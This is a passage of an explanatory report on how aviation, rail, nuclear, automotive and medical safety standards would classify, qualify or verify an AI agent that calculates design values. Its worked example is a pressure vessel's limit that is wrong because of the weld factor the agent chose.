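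For T3 tools, the company also needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. The evidence can combine a history of successful use with validation, and the validation records must state the version, the functions tested, the test cases and the results. The company has to qualify each new version, although it can reuse earlier evidence if the new version is unlikely to contain new faults. CASS adds that companies cannot assume this for complex tools such as compilers. It would also be difficult to argue that a retrained language model is unlikely to contain new faults.

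Without evidence of conformance, the standard still allows a company to use a T3 tool if the company has effective measures to control failures of the safety system caused by the tool's faults. For the vessel, a second, independent shutdown system might do this if its limit came from a separate calculation based on the weld records, because a second controller loaded with the agent's figure would repeat the mistake.

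Slotosch and colleagues write that IEC 61508, unlike ISO 26262, gives a company no way to avoid qualifying a T3 tool. They are broadly right about the classification, because checking the output does not move a tool out of T3. But the measures that CASS lists and the allowance for missing evidence give an assessor more discretion than Slotosch and colleagues suggest.

The agent belongs in T3 whether or not an engineer verifies its limit before it enters the controller's data. Without verification, the agent needs evidence of conformance. If an engineer verifies the limit every time, that counts as a measure against the agent's errors. Some assessors may accept this in place of a full case for the tool, but the standard has no automatic exemption like the one TCL1 provides. The company would have a simpler argument if the engineer calculated the limit independently, entered that figure, and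 used the agent's result only for comparison.

A company could also put the agent in T1 by calling it a design support tool that generates no code, even though an engineer then copies its figure into the controller's requirements. T3 is the better reading because the figure contributes indirectly to the controller's data, but the standard's own example of a T1 tool makes the mistake easy to make. EL-Sayed criticizes the standard for this kind of loophole, because a T1 tool needs no qualification or risk analysis even where its errors could affect safety.

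The next edition should narrow the gap. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of part 3, adds a mandatory annex on confidence in support tools. As EL-Sayed described the scheme in 2024, the requirements depend on the tool's impact, the importance of the safety function and the chance of detecting an error, much as in the automotive standard. A tool that generates output for the most important functions needs level 1 if people detect errors directly in its input or output, level 3 if they can detect them only in data derived from it, and level 4 if they don't detect them in either way. Level 1 mainly requires a usage plan and user documentation. Level 4 also requires a verified architecture and module tests with measured coverage, which a language model's supplier could hardly provide for the model itself.

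The draft scheme also exempts tools whose errors have negligible impact compared with human errors. A company might use that wording to argue that an agent needs no qualification because it makes fewer mistakes than the company's engineers. *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a catalogue entry from Albania's standards body, DPS, lists the final text as reaching the formal approval stage in June 2026 and the 2010 edition as still the published one.

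### The table entry on artificial intelligence

Part 3 of IEC 61508 does not recommend AI for fault correction above SIL 1, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Fault correction here means software that works out how to respond to faults while the safety system is running. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from Analog Devices, describes the entry too broadly, as though it covered all uses of AI. Some engineers also believe that the standard already rules AI out.

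The entry's place in the standard supports the narrower reading. It is in Table A.2, which covers the architecture of the safety software. The contents list of the first edition (IEC, 1998) shows a separate table, A.3, for support tools and programming languages. Table A.2 also lists some methods for developing software, but this entry is among its techniques for handling faults, which operate inside the product. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2009) describes, for example, a separate computer that monitors the main one and keeps it from entering an unsafe state. The clause on AI that Analog Devices quotes is about supporting "supervisory actions" in a system's channels.

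An agent that calculates a pressure limit before anyone builds the controller is a support tool, so the entry does not apply to it. Where the entry does apply, a company may still use a technique marked "not recommended" if it justifies the choice, as Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*.

### Rail

The European rail software standard, EN 50716, uses the same three tool classes as IEC 61508. It replaced EN 50128 in 2023, but most free accounts of the rail rules still describe the older standard. A passage of EN 50128 that Bagnara quotes covers tools that replace manual work. A company can show that such a tool's output is sound by putting it through the same steps as if a person had produced it. The company can also replace those steps with other methods if it argues that the software's integrity does not suffer.

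This works well for a checked result. If the vessel were part of a train's braking system, the company could send the agent's calculation to the same independent checker who would otherwise check an engineer's. If the company relied on the result without that check, it would need a convincing substitute. EL-Sayed mentions built-in error detection as one form of evidence under EN 50128, but an agent that checks its own answer may repeat its mistake.

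Even the checked result depends on the assumption that any mistakes are the kind engineers make, because companies designed their checking steps around those. An engineer who works with welded vessels every day is unlikely to forget the weld factor, so a checker used to that engineer's work may not think to look for it.

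## How nuclear rules treat programs that produce design calculations

A company that uses a computer program for safety-related calculations at a US nuclear plant can either check every result independently or show in advance that the program gives correct results. The nuclear rules provide this choice specifically for calculation software, such as programs that compute stresses in pipes. Equipment counts as safety-related if the plant relies on it to contain the reactor coolant, shut the reactor down or limit the release of radiation in an accident.

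### Verification by people other than the designers

The basic rule is Criterion III, on design control, in Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations. Companies must verify or check that a design is adequate, for example through a design review, an alternate or simplified calculation, or a suitable test programme. People other than the original designers must do the checking, although they can belong to the same organization. According to an abridged copy from Animated Software (2003), the criterion applies to stress, thermal, hydraulic and accident analyses, among other work. A pressure limit comes from a stress analysis, so it needs this verification whether an engineer or an agent calculated it.

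Suppose the pressure vessel holds gas that operates safety-related valves in a reactor. (A real vessel of this kind may come under a different section of the ASME code, but the same formula is adequate for this example.) As before, the agent reports 2.46 MPa instead of 2.09 MPa because it set the weld factor E to 1.0. A design reviewer who compares the inputs with the weld records will find the error. An engineer who does an alternate calculation will find it only if they choose E independently. A pressure test would probably miss it, because the vessel would probably hold at 2.46 MPa. Under Criterion III, the company chooses which method to use.

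It is also unclear who counts as the designer when an agent does the calculation, and so whether the engineer who gave it the task can act as the independent verifier. Many nuclear companies follow the quality standard NQA-1 to meet Appendix B, and its rule for supervisors suggests that treating the agent as the author would not be enough to make the engineer independent. ASME sells the standard, so this paragraph relies on clauses from the 2008 edition reproduced in an audit checklist by EFCOG (2020), a group of US Department of Energy contractors. A supervisor can verify the design of a computer program only if they left the choice of approach and inputs to others, or if nobody else in the organization is competent to verify it. By analogy, an engineer who chose the agent's data sheet and told it which formula to use should not be the verifier. Under the standard, "cursory supervisory reviews"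 are also not enough.

Appendix B was still in force in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50*, an unofficial copy. The NRC proposed changes to its quality assurance rules on 1 July 2026, in a package of 17 measures, by Power Magazine's count. The NRC said the proposal would let companies choose a new, internationally aligned quality standard.

### Verifying the program or verifying each result

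NQA-1 applies the same principle to computer programs used in design analysis. In the wording EFCOG reproduces, a program's acceptability "shall be preverified or the results verified with the design analysis for each ...". To verify a program in advance, a company must show that the program solves its built-in mathematical model correctly, within defined limits for each input, and that the model gives a valid solution to the specific physical problem.

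Engineers can test both points for a pipe-stress program because its equations are fixed, but an agent picks a formula for each task, so it has no fixed model. The agent's script could also pass both tests and still give the wrong limit if an input is wrong, as in the vessel example.

NQA-1 requires the record of a design analysis to list the inputs and their sources, the assumptions, the program's name and revision, the evidence that somebody verified the program, and the reasons it suits the problem. An agent's report that gives E = 1.0 without naming a weld record would fail this requirement, and an auditor could see that without redoing the calculation. But an agent could cite a weld record and misread it, so somebody still has to check the value against the record.

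Companies must compare a design program's test results with hand calculations, results from comparable proven programs, or experimental data and technical literature. They must test the program again after installing it on a different computer or making significant changes to the operating system. They must also document, approve and test every change to software that they control under the standard. A company that uses a language model through a supplier's servers may not know when such changes happen.

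### How a company dedicates a piping program

Most calculation programs come from commercial developers who do not work under a nuclear quality programme. Before a nuclear company can rely on one for safety-related work, it must put the program through commercial-grade dedication, the process for accepting products made outside such a programme. Dedication should provide reasonable assurance that the product will perform its safety function, and the rules then treat it as equivalent to one made under Appendix B.

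The NRC announced its first guidance on dedicating calculation software, Regulatory Guide 1.231, in *Acceptance of Commercial-Grade Design and Analysis Computer Programs for Nuclear Power Plants* (2016). The guide endorses a method from *Plant Engineering* (2013), report 1025243 of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body. Companies can use other methods if they justify them. Jackson explained to nuclear auditors in *Regulatory Guide 1.231* (2017) that the guide covers safety-related uses of programs for finite-element, piping, seismic, thermal, accident and other analyses. It does not cover software installed in the plant.

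The guide also excludes tools for developing and testing installed software, such as compilers. The guide seems to cover an agent that calculates the vessel's limit for the designers, because the agent analyses plant equipment. If the agent also writes the limit into the controller's data files, the NRC could treat it as one of the excluded tools.

EPRI explains dedication by comparing a program to a drilling machine. A factory can use an ordinary commercial machine if inspectors measure every finished part. If they can't, the factory has to make sure that the machine and its drill bits always produce the right dimensions, and may have to check the bits before and after each production run.

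One of EPRI's examples is a program that calculates pipe stresses in a reactor's coolant system. Engineers will use the results, which nobody will verify independently, to design pipe supports. The engineer responsible for the purchase first classifies the program by asking what would happen if it failed. Wrong stresses could lead to bad supports and then to broken pipes, so the program is safety-related and needs dedication.

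The engineer then identifies its critical characteristics, the properties that would give reasonable assurance of safe performance if somebody verified them. For the piping program these include correct and complete functions, accurate results, and valid ranges for the inputs. There are four ways to verify them:

1. Test and inspect the program after delivery.
2. Survey the supplier's quality controls.
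3. Witness the supplier's work during development.
4. Use the performance record of the supplier and the product.

In the example, the developer refuses a survey or any witnessing, so the engineer relies on tests. The engineer's team runs the program on the computer system where people will use it, with several scenarios for each type of calculation. The inputs cover the permitted ranges and some values outside them. The team works out the acceptable answers beforehand and confirms them by other means. The engineer records the evaluation and results clearly enough for a similarly trained person to reach the same conclusions.

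A company can therefore dedicate a program without seeing how its developer built it, whereas the upper levels of DO-330 in aviation require design data. The nuclear rules do not exclude a language model just because nobody can read its reasoning from its internal numbers.

However, the acceptance covers only a limited range of uses. In another EPRI example, a company had accepted ANSYS Release 12 for models with up to 300,000 unknowns. ANSYS is a finite-element program, which divides a structure into small pieces and solves equations for each. The company could use the same release for a static analysis of a diesel generator building, with 200,000 unknowns, without further work. An earthquake analysis of piping had only 1,000 unknowns but needed a new evaluation, because the company had tested a different method of applying the earthquake loads. A company must also review its evaluation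 and acceptance when it adopts a new version of a program.

Some specialists thought the method was too vague. P. Lynne Valdez, a software quality specialist who had worked on the first version of EPRI's report, urged the NRC not to endorse it. The NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide (DG)-1305* records the objection that characteristics such as "correctness" are too vague to test meaningfully. The agency replied that these were only illustrations and that the report had more specific examples elsewhere. Those examples include an accuracy of plus or minus X%, which leaves the company to choose X. Engineers can set a sensible number for a piping program, but for an agent they would first have to decide what a correct choice of weld factor is and which document proves it.

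### The same steps for an agent

If nobody verifies the limit the agent produces, the agent is safety-related and needs dedication, because a wrong limit could overstress a safety-related vessel. The table lists plausible critical characteristics, adapted from EPRI's, and how far a company could verify them in advance.

| Critical characteristic | What the company would have to show | Can it verify this in advance? |
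|---|---|---|
| Version identity | The model, its standing instructions and its software are the ones tested | Yes, if it stores the model; otherwise only with the supplier's help |
| Accuracy of the arithmetic | The limit matches the formula to within a set tolerance | Yes for a fixed script, but not for scripts the agent has yet to write |
| Input range | The agent handles all permitted values of S, E, t and R and rejects others | Largely for the numbers, but not for every document they might come from |
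| Error handling | The agent stops if weld records are missing or contradictory | Only for cases the testers think of |
| Repeatability | The agent gives the same limit each time for the same vessel | It can measure this in tests, but not for every request |
| Choice of inputs | E matches the weld records for every vessel | Only for the vessels in the test |

The last row matters most in the vessel example, and it has no close equivalent for a piping program. EPRI describes the piping program as calculating stress from "verified design input", so engineers settle the inputs before the program runs, whereas the agent settles some of them itself. The failures EPRI lists include conceptual errors, such as using a program outside its intended purpose. With ordinary software the user makes that mistake, but an agent can make it on its own by applying a rule for seamless vessels to a welded one.

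EPRI argues for testing on the grounds that if a program gives accurate results across its intended uses and inputs, a company can be reasonably sure that normal use will not trigger a hidden fault. This argument holds fairly well for a program that runs the same equations on every input. A pressure calculator that is correct for walls of 8 mm and 10 mm is very likely to be correct for 9 mm. But an agent that reads one weld record correctly may misread the next because of an unusual layout or an ambiguous abbreviation, so passing the tests is weaker evidence that it will handle untested records correctly.

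The other three methods offer limited help. A survey of the supplier faces the same obstacles as an evaluation of a tool's development process under ISO 26262. A customer can't witness the training of a model that already exists. EPRI treats performance history mainly as a guide to how strictly to apply the other methods.

The regulations may also make an agent ineligible for dedication. Under the definition that EPRI quotes from them, a product is not commercial-grade if any of its critical characteristics can't be verified. Some companies thought this excluded software, because its quality depends on checks during development, but the NRC decided that audits, examinations and tests could confirm afterwards that developers had done those checks properly. An inspector could still say that an agent does not meet the definition, because its choice of inputs can be verified only by checking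 each calculation.

A company could reply that the rules require only reasonable assurance, which EPRI defines as a justifiable level of confidence based on objective and measurable facts. To support this, the company might limit the agent to one type of vessel and one form of weld record, store a fixed version of the model, and test it on hundreds of past cases. That would be a serious argument, and EPRI's method does not rule it out. But EPRI's report and the NRC's replies to comments do not cover a tool that chooses its own inputs. The NRC has since examined such problems in a separate gap analysis of its rules for AI.

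The NRC agreed to state in its guide that the use of a program after dedication remains subject to Criterion III, so someone other than the designer must still verify the design. The protection this gives depends on what the verifier checks. With a dedicated piping program, a verifier can reasonably accept the arithmetic and concentrate on the inputs. If the verifier does the same with the agent, treating its data sheet and instructions as the inputs, the verifier can find both correct and still miss a wrong weld factor.

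A company must also screen any fault it finds in a program it has dedicated and, where the rules require it, report the fault to the NRC. After the PIPESTRESS error, engineers could trace the fault to a subroutine and identify the affected plants. If a dedicated agent gives one wrong weld factor, there is no faulty line of code to trace, so the company would probably have to recheck every limit the agent had produced.

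### Checking every limit instead

For the vessel, checking every limit is far easier than dedicating the agent. In a few minutes, the engineer looks up the weld type, finds E = 0.85, calculates 2.09 MPa and rejects the agent's figure. If someone independently verifies the agent's result every time, EPRI's method classifies the agent as non-safety-related and it needs no dedication, though the company may still apply extra quality controls. The company does not have to repeat its acceptance work whenever the supplier changes the model, because it relies on the engineer's calculation.

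The check has to go further for the agent than it would for ordinary software. In one of EPRI's examples, an engineering firm avoids dedicating an earthquake analysis program because its procedures require someone to verify the mathematical accuracy of every result with an alternative calculation. That alone would not catch a wrong weld factor, so the procedure for the agent should require the checker to start from the vessel's records rather than the agent's list of inputs. The company also could not use another language model for the alternative calculation, because EPRI expects a comparable program to be proven.

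The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* for the draft guide notes that the complexity of modern programs has made their calculations hard to verify by alternative methods. No engineer can reproduce a finite-element analysis with 200,000 unknowns by hand. Companies dedicate such programs so that they do not have to reproduce each calculation, but the dedication does not cover the choices an agent makes when it sets up the analysis.

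A generated program, such as a small pressure calculator, fits the NQA-1 rule on advance verification well because it has one formula and four numerical inputs, and engineers can define and test the range of each input. A second engineer would still verify the user's choice of E as part of the design.

### Language models and plant changes

The nuclear industry has used language models more for regulatory paperwork than for design calculations. Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations lets plants make some changes without prior approval. Staff first determine whether the section applies to a change, then screen the change for possible effects on safety functions, and do a full evaluation if the screening shows that one is needed. *Automating 50.59s with AI*, which Bradley Fox presented at an NRC workshop in September 2025, describes attempts to automate this work. Fox runs Nuclearn, a company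 that sells AI software to nuclear plants and reports that more than 65 reactors use it.

Simply giving the task to a general-purpose model did not work well. Fox asked Claude Opus 4.1, then a leading model, to screen a case in which a plant had not performed a scheduled turbine valve test. Its answer used four screening questions, although Fox says the industry guideline has two, and mixed up separate stages of the process. The example shows that the model departed from the procedure, but it does not establish that the model's conclusion about the plant was wrong. Newer models may well avoid these mistakes.

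Nuclearn's solution was to break the work into small pieces. The first stage alone, which Fox rates as easy for people, took more than 20 steps and more than 80 calls to a language model. Some agents search for plant documents or requirements, and another challenges the analysis. Fox considered the first two stages "deployable today". Fox estimates that a plant does roughly 100 initial determinations and 10 screenings for every full evaluation, so the first two stages account for most of the volume.

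Full evaluations were much harder, and Fox found it difficult to guide a model to the rigour of human engineers. One evaluation concerned a change involving a computer code for neutron exposure at a plant labelled WF3. Staff needed a chain of technical documents, a precedent from the Catawba plant and knowledge of Catawba's own licence to answer its questions. Some evaluations also require new engineering calculations. Fox answered "Maybe" on whether the finished reports were technically rigorous enough, but was much more confident that the software speeds up engineers' research.

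This is a vendor's account, and it includes no error rates or comparison with engineers' evaluations. Its caution about the hardest work is more persuasive because Nuclearn would gain from claiming more. Later uses include an AI-drafted licensing document for a reactor, but that is a different task from producing a new design calculation. When a 50.59 evaluation needs such a calculation for safety-related equipment, Criterion III applies to the calculation, and the company must have someone other than its author verify it.

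## What regulators and standards bodies say about AI tools

Most official guidance on AI in safety-critical engineering covers AI that runs inside a product, such as a camera system that helps an aircraft land by recognizing the runway. Engineers use an agent that calculates a pressure limit during design, and only its result goes into the aircraft. The two uses require different evidence, but they are easy to confuse because regulators write about both under headings such as "trustworthy AI".

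A neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples, would be part of the product if it ran in the vessel's controller and decided when to shut the process down. If the controller runs ordinary software and an AI agent supplied its limit of 2.46 MPa, the AI is a tool. By late 2026 regulators had written hundreds of pages about AI as part of a product and very little about AI as a tool, and most of what they had written was not binding.

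### EASA's test for AI tools

EASA makes the clearest statement about tools in its paper for the September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. EASA says that the need for qualification depends on whether people rely on unverified outputs. The statement covers AI tools that "approved organisations" use, which include companies approved to design, build or maintain aircraft.

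EASA's paragraph therefore applies more broadly than DO-178C, whose tool rules can fail to cover an agent that gives system designers a wrong limit. EASA's wording would cover that agent because the designers rely on its figure in safety-related work. It would also change how EASA treats structural calculations, where it has so far assessed the results but not the tools.

Under EASA's paper, each area of aviation would apply its own "risk-based filter" to decide which tools need qualification, but the paper doesn't set qualification levels or define full and independent verification. An engineer who recalculates the vessel's limit from the agent's own list of inputs has checked it independently, but not fully, because the inputs themselves remain unchecked. A second agent built on the same model might check every step, but it would hardly be independent. In a passage on human oversight, EASA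 warns that just placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, which suggests that it would not accept a signature on a plausible report as verification.

The paper is not binding, but further material may follow. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a November 2025 presentation by Waller, lists three strands of work for 2024 to 2027: a new issue of the agency's concept paper on AI, a rulemaking task, and "trustworthy AI tools". EASA therefore treats tools as a separate subject, although nearly all the published text has come from the other two strands.

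### Europe's drafts for AI in aviation systems

EASA began its AI rulemaking with a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. EASA wrote it in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024. The Act is binding, but the detailed aviation specifications in the notice are only proposals.

The notice covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). These levels describe how an AI system shares decisions with its user. A company could easily classify an agent that helps an engineer as Level 1, but that would not show whether the agent's wrong answers could get into a design unnoticed, which is what tool classification is meant to assess.

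The proposal also does not cover language models. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* says that it covers systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data, and that EASA intends to add generative AI later. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In the terms of reference for the task, EASA lists holders of design approvals among those affected and plans to amend all related certification specifications. The final rules could therefore reach design offices, although approval holders would be affected anyway because they design products that contain AI.

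EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), symbolic AI (reasoning from an explicit store of knowledge) and systems that act with little or no human involvement. In early December EASA still listed it as a proposed issue. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, the concept paper now covers language models, and companies could use off-the-shelf models under strict limits on how critical the application is. These provisions concern models that become part of an aviation system. EASA uses concept papers to explore future rules, so they are not binding.

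Industry is writing a standard on the same subject, ED-324/ARP6983, which describes how to develop machine-learning components for aviation. It is a joint project of EUROCAE and the US body SAE. In June 2026, ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the end of the year as the planned publication date, and Tan still described the standard as a draft in October. The committees writing it published their statement of concerns about AI in 2021, so the work has taken at least five years. The standard covers components of the product, and a company that buys an agent to do calculations would not be developing such a component.

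### What learning assurance is

The European documents are based on learning assurance. Engineers normally justify safety-critical software by tracing each piece of code to a requirement. This is impossible for a trained model, so learning assurance relies on evidence about the data and the training instead.

EASA gives the fullest account in Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024, which it says is not yet definitive guidance. It defines learning assurance as the planned work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, including on data that it has not seen before. The work runs roughly as follows:

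1. Developers write requirements for the AI component and define its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it has to work.
2. They collect, label and check data that represents those conditions, and divide it into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They train the model and verify it with the test data.
4. They convert the trained model into software for the equipment that will run it, and verify it again.
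5. They verify the finished component against its requirements.

EASA calls the development process for machine learning W-shaped. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. The work on data and training adds a second dip between them.

The method suits a runway camera well because developers can list the distances, weather and light in which the camera has to work, then collect images for each. For an agent, even listing the conditions is difficult. A company can set a range for the vessel's wall thickness, but it can't easily set one for all the ways fabricators record a weld.

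### Learning assurance for a model that somebody else trained

EASA requires less work from a company that buys a trained model. The company needs its own test data but does not have to assemble training data. It assesses whether the model suits the new use and whether the documentation is adequate. It can take credit from the supplier's documentation for several objectives about the training, but if that documentation is insufficient, the company must meet those objectives itself.

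An engineering firm that licenses a language model would soon run into that condition. The table applies some of EASA's objectives to an agent that calculates pressure limits.

| Evidence | Could the firm provide it? |
|---|---|
| A defined range of conditions for the intended use | Yes for numbers such as wall thickness, but only partly for documents |
| Test data for that use | Yes, from past vessels and their weld records |
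| Independence of the test data from the training data | Only with the supplier's help, because published calculations may have been in the training data |
| Bounds on how well the model performs on new data | Only if the supplier has calculated them for this kind of task |
| Control of the model's version and documents | Only as far as the supplier allows |
| Deactivation of functions that the firm does not use | Hardly, because a language model has no separate function for each task |

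Suppliers would also have difficulty with the fourth row. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so a supplier has no defined set of conditions for which to calculate such bounds. A firm could train the model further on its own weld records, but EASA would then expect evidence about the new data and training as well as the original model.

EASA admits that no accepted methods yet exist for some objectives at the highest levels of criticality. In Issue 02 it therefore plans to accept machine learning at first only in components below levels A and B, the two most demanding. It would accept models that learn from unlabelled data only at level D. This policy would keep a neural network out of a level A controller, but in setting the limit EASA does not mention an agent that calculates a constant for the same controller, even though a wrong constant could be just as dangerous.

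One part of Issue 02 does cover design work. A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a slower physics-based simulation, and aircraft companies use such models to explore designs or, in some cases, to replace the simulation. All of EASA's learning assurance objectives apply to surrogates that use machine learning. EASA warns that a surrogate is "another step away from reality", and it also requires the company to record how accurate the original simulation is and deal with the extra uncertainty that comes from imitating it.

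EASA planned to link surrogate models to DO-330 in the next issue, and to add a tailored table of tool qualification levels later, for fields that have no rules on software development. These could include structural analysis. This is the closest Issue 02 comes to qualifying AI as a tool. Engineers can test a surrogate by running it and the original simulation on the same thousand designs and measuring the differences. But an agent's choice of weld factor has no original simulation to compare it with, so somebody would first have to produce a correct reading of each vessel's records by hand.

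### The FAA's position

The FAA has published a plan for AI safety and rules for its own staff, but neither creates a separate route for a manufacturer's AI tools. The executive summary of the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) notes interest in everything from "offline applications" to autonomy on board aircraft. Design tools could count as offline applications. The Air Current described the roadmap as a plan for developing assurance methods and a "living document" with seven guiding principles and an incremental approach. The roadmap places no requirements on companies.

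The Air Current also noted the FAA's emphasis on treating AI as a tool rather than a human. This use of "tool" does not imply tool qualification. It applies equally to AI on board an aircraft, and it does not make a runway camera a software tool as DO-330 defines the term.

FAA personnel must not cite generative AI "as direct evidence or authority" for a determination or decision, according to Gilbert's *FAA Sets Interim AI Policy for Agency Personnel* (2025). If the same principle applied to manufacturers, a company could not use an agent's report to prove that a pressure limit is right. It would need the weld record and a calculation that somebody had checked. But the FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) covers only the agency's employees and contractors, and its cancellation date was 23 March 2026. In August, the FAA's parent department issued the *U.S. Department of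 Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), which also concerns internal use.

A US manufacturer that wants to rely on an agent therefore has to work with AC 20-115D and DO-330, or propose another method, for which there is little published guidance.

### International standards with a place for AI tools

The standards bodies ISO and IEC have included design tools in their work on AI from the start. Their technical report TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers the use of AI to develop safety functions, which would include an agent that calculates a limit for a safety controller. It also covers AI inside safety functions, and the use of conventional safety functions to protect people from an AI-controlled machine.

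ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) has more on the problems with AI than on tools. Its contents page lists chapters on AI in safety-related systems, verification and protective architectures, but no chapter heading mentions tools. The headings on verification problems include the lack of a specification written in advance, limited test coverage, unpredictability and drift over time, most of which also apply to an agent.

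In the introduction, ISO/IEC distinguish cases where the scientific relationship between the main parameters is known from cases where it isn't. Where it is known, a model can be transparent and complete enough to satisfy ordinary safety requirements. The vessel formula is such a relationship, but the agent's reading of a weld record isn't, so a company could meet the condition for the formula and still not meet it for the reading.

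The technical report contains no requirements. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, will be a technical specification, which can contain requirements but binds a company only if a contract or regulator calls for it. According to BSI, one part of the series gives examples, including some of AI used to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions". A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series, and the functional safety specialists come from the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508.

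ELISA's slides from June 2026 listed the document as a draft with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Of the texts still being drafted, this appendix is probably the most relevant to an industrial company. It could close the T1 loophole in IEC 61508 by classifying the agent according to how engineers use its answer.

The car industry's counterpart, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), is mainly about AI inside vehicles. Its text on tools covers confidence in the software that developers use to build an AI model. A car maker would need that text when training a network to recognize pedestrians, but would still use the tool rules in ISO 26262 for an agent that calculates a tank's pressure limit.

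### The nuclear gap on "special computations"

The US nuclear regulator has looked more closely than most at whether its rules can accommodate AI calculations. It commissioned the Southwest Research Institute to review its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply. In October 2024, the institute reported potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories.

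One category is "special computations". According to Nuclear Engineering International, AI could support such calculations, particularly where a model could learn from existing databases, but the institute considered the guidance generally insufficient for evaluating the results. The institute recommended guidance on testing and documenting AI computations and predictions. Companies also need to know how much supporting documentation to supply.

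The regulations themselves are more flexible and mostly let companies choose their calculation methods. The two exceptions are models of the emergency core cooling system and models of fracture toughness (a material's resistance to cracking), which must be physics-based and have particular attributes. A neural network trained on past results would conflict with that requirement. An agent that sets up and runs an approved physics program might not, because the program would still do the physics calculations. However, the agent could give the program the wrong inputs, and the requirement would not prevent that.

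The NRC summarises the same assessment more favourably on a web page last updated on 5 November 2026, calling the framework "generally sufficient". The two descriptions are compatible, because the rules generally permit AI calculations but NRC reviewers have little guidance on how to judge them.

The NRC now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it means AI, even for ordinary language processing that sorts reports of plant events. Readers who search the agency's site for "artificial intelligence" may miss newer pages, and those who find them may wrongly think the NRC is writing about machines that surpass people.

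Dennis (2025) presented an NRC working group's assessment of nine options for addressing the gaps in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* in September 2025.

| Preferred | Less desirable |
|---|---|
| A report in the NRC's technical series (NUREG) | Revising existing guides one by one |
| A research information letter | Relying on consensus standards for AI |
| Interim guidance for NRC staff | Leaving the regulations and guidance unchanged |
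| A desk guide for NRC staff | Starting a new rulemaking |
| A single regulatory guide for all uses of AI | |

Only a new rulemaking, listed in the right-hand column, would place new binding requirements on companies. The group based its preferences on the known uses of AI and the maturity of the technology in the nuclear industry. Its doubts about consensus standards fit the institute's finding that existing AI standards do not readily address the gaps. The group recommended choosing a suitable kind of document for each technical area, so guidance on cybersecurity or plant monitoring could well appear before anything on design calculations.

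For now, a company's best option is probably to talk to the NRC early. Dennis reports that meetings and draft documents before a formal application have proved useful. Whatever the company and the NRC agree, commercial-grade dedication and the requirement for independent design verification still apply to the vessel's limit.

### Medicine's stricter line on generative models

Medical regulators are a useful comparison because they have written about AI that helps make or assess a product without becoming part of it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalized its guidance on computer software assurance in September 2025. The guidance covers software that companies use to make medical devices or run their quality systems, and lets them match their testing to the harm a failure could cause. Like other FDA guidance, it is not binding.

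A separate FDA draft covers AI that produces information for decisions on the safety, effectiveness or quality of medicines, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes regulations. It excludes drug discovery, and also office work such as drafting submissions, as long as that work does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. Companies would assess a model's credibility according to its risk and context of use. An engineering regulator could similarly cover the agent's pressure limit but exclude its help with the wording of the report.

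The EU's draft Annex 22, on AI in the manufacture of medicines, is much stricter. The European Commission published it for comment in July 2025 as an annex to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice. For critical uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft allows only models that no longer learn and that give the same output for the same input. It excludes generative AI and language models from these uses. Companies could use them in less critical work if qualified staff made sure the outputs were suitable.

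A rule of this kind is easy to apply because an inspector only has to ask what type of model the company used. But it treats the type of model as more important than whether anyone checks the output. A ban would add little if an engineer recalculated every pressure limit from the weld records, because a wrong answer from the agent would then do no harm. Without such checks, a conventional program that repeats the same error could be just as dangerous, as PIPESTRESS showed.

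### Whether AI tools need rules of their own

The existing rules classify tools by the possible effects of their errors, regardless of how the tools work internally. A company that checks every limit can already use an agent under the aviation, automotive or nuclear rules. A new category for AI could make a sensible arrangement like this harder to approve.

AI-specific documents also go out of date quickly. NPA 2025-07 left out generative AI when engineers were already using it. Defining "AI tool" would also be difficult in borderline cases. For example, a generated program that engineers have verified and frozen is ordinary software, and applying AI-specific rules to it because of its origin would waste effort.

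The case for new guidance is stronger where a company wants to rely on the agent's answers without checking each one. Dennis notes that without guidance, both applicants and evaluators struggle to judge whether a submission is complete. If a company tested its agent on 300 past vessels, the regulator would have no published basis for accepting that number or asking for 3,000. Different assessors could reach opposite decisions about the same evidence. Meanwhile, suppliers are building products for this market. Ryan reports that a system that helps engineers work through certification requirements was one of the ten finalists in a contest at EASA's September 2026 conference on AI.

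Even a company that checks everything would benefit from a few definitions. Most of the existing rules on independence were written when the checker was a person or a conventional program. They do not settle whether two language models from different suppliers count as independent, or whether the engineer who instructed the agent can verify its work. EASA's paragraph on full and independent verification would be much more useful with two pages of examples, which an authority could publish without a new law or classification scheme.

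Regulators and standards bodies would need longer to write guidance for results that engineers rely on. They would have to decide what evidence is enough for a tool that chooses its own inputs. Learning assurance does not give them a ready answer, because most of that evidence belongs to the model's supplier. They would also need a specification of correct behaviour to judge the agent against, and nobody has yet shown how to write one.

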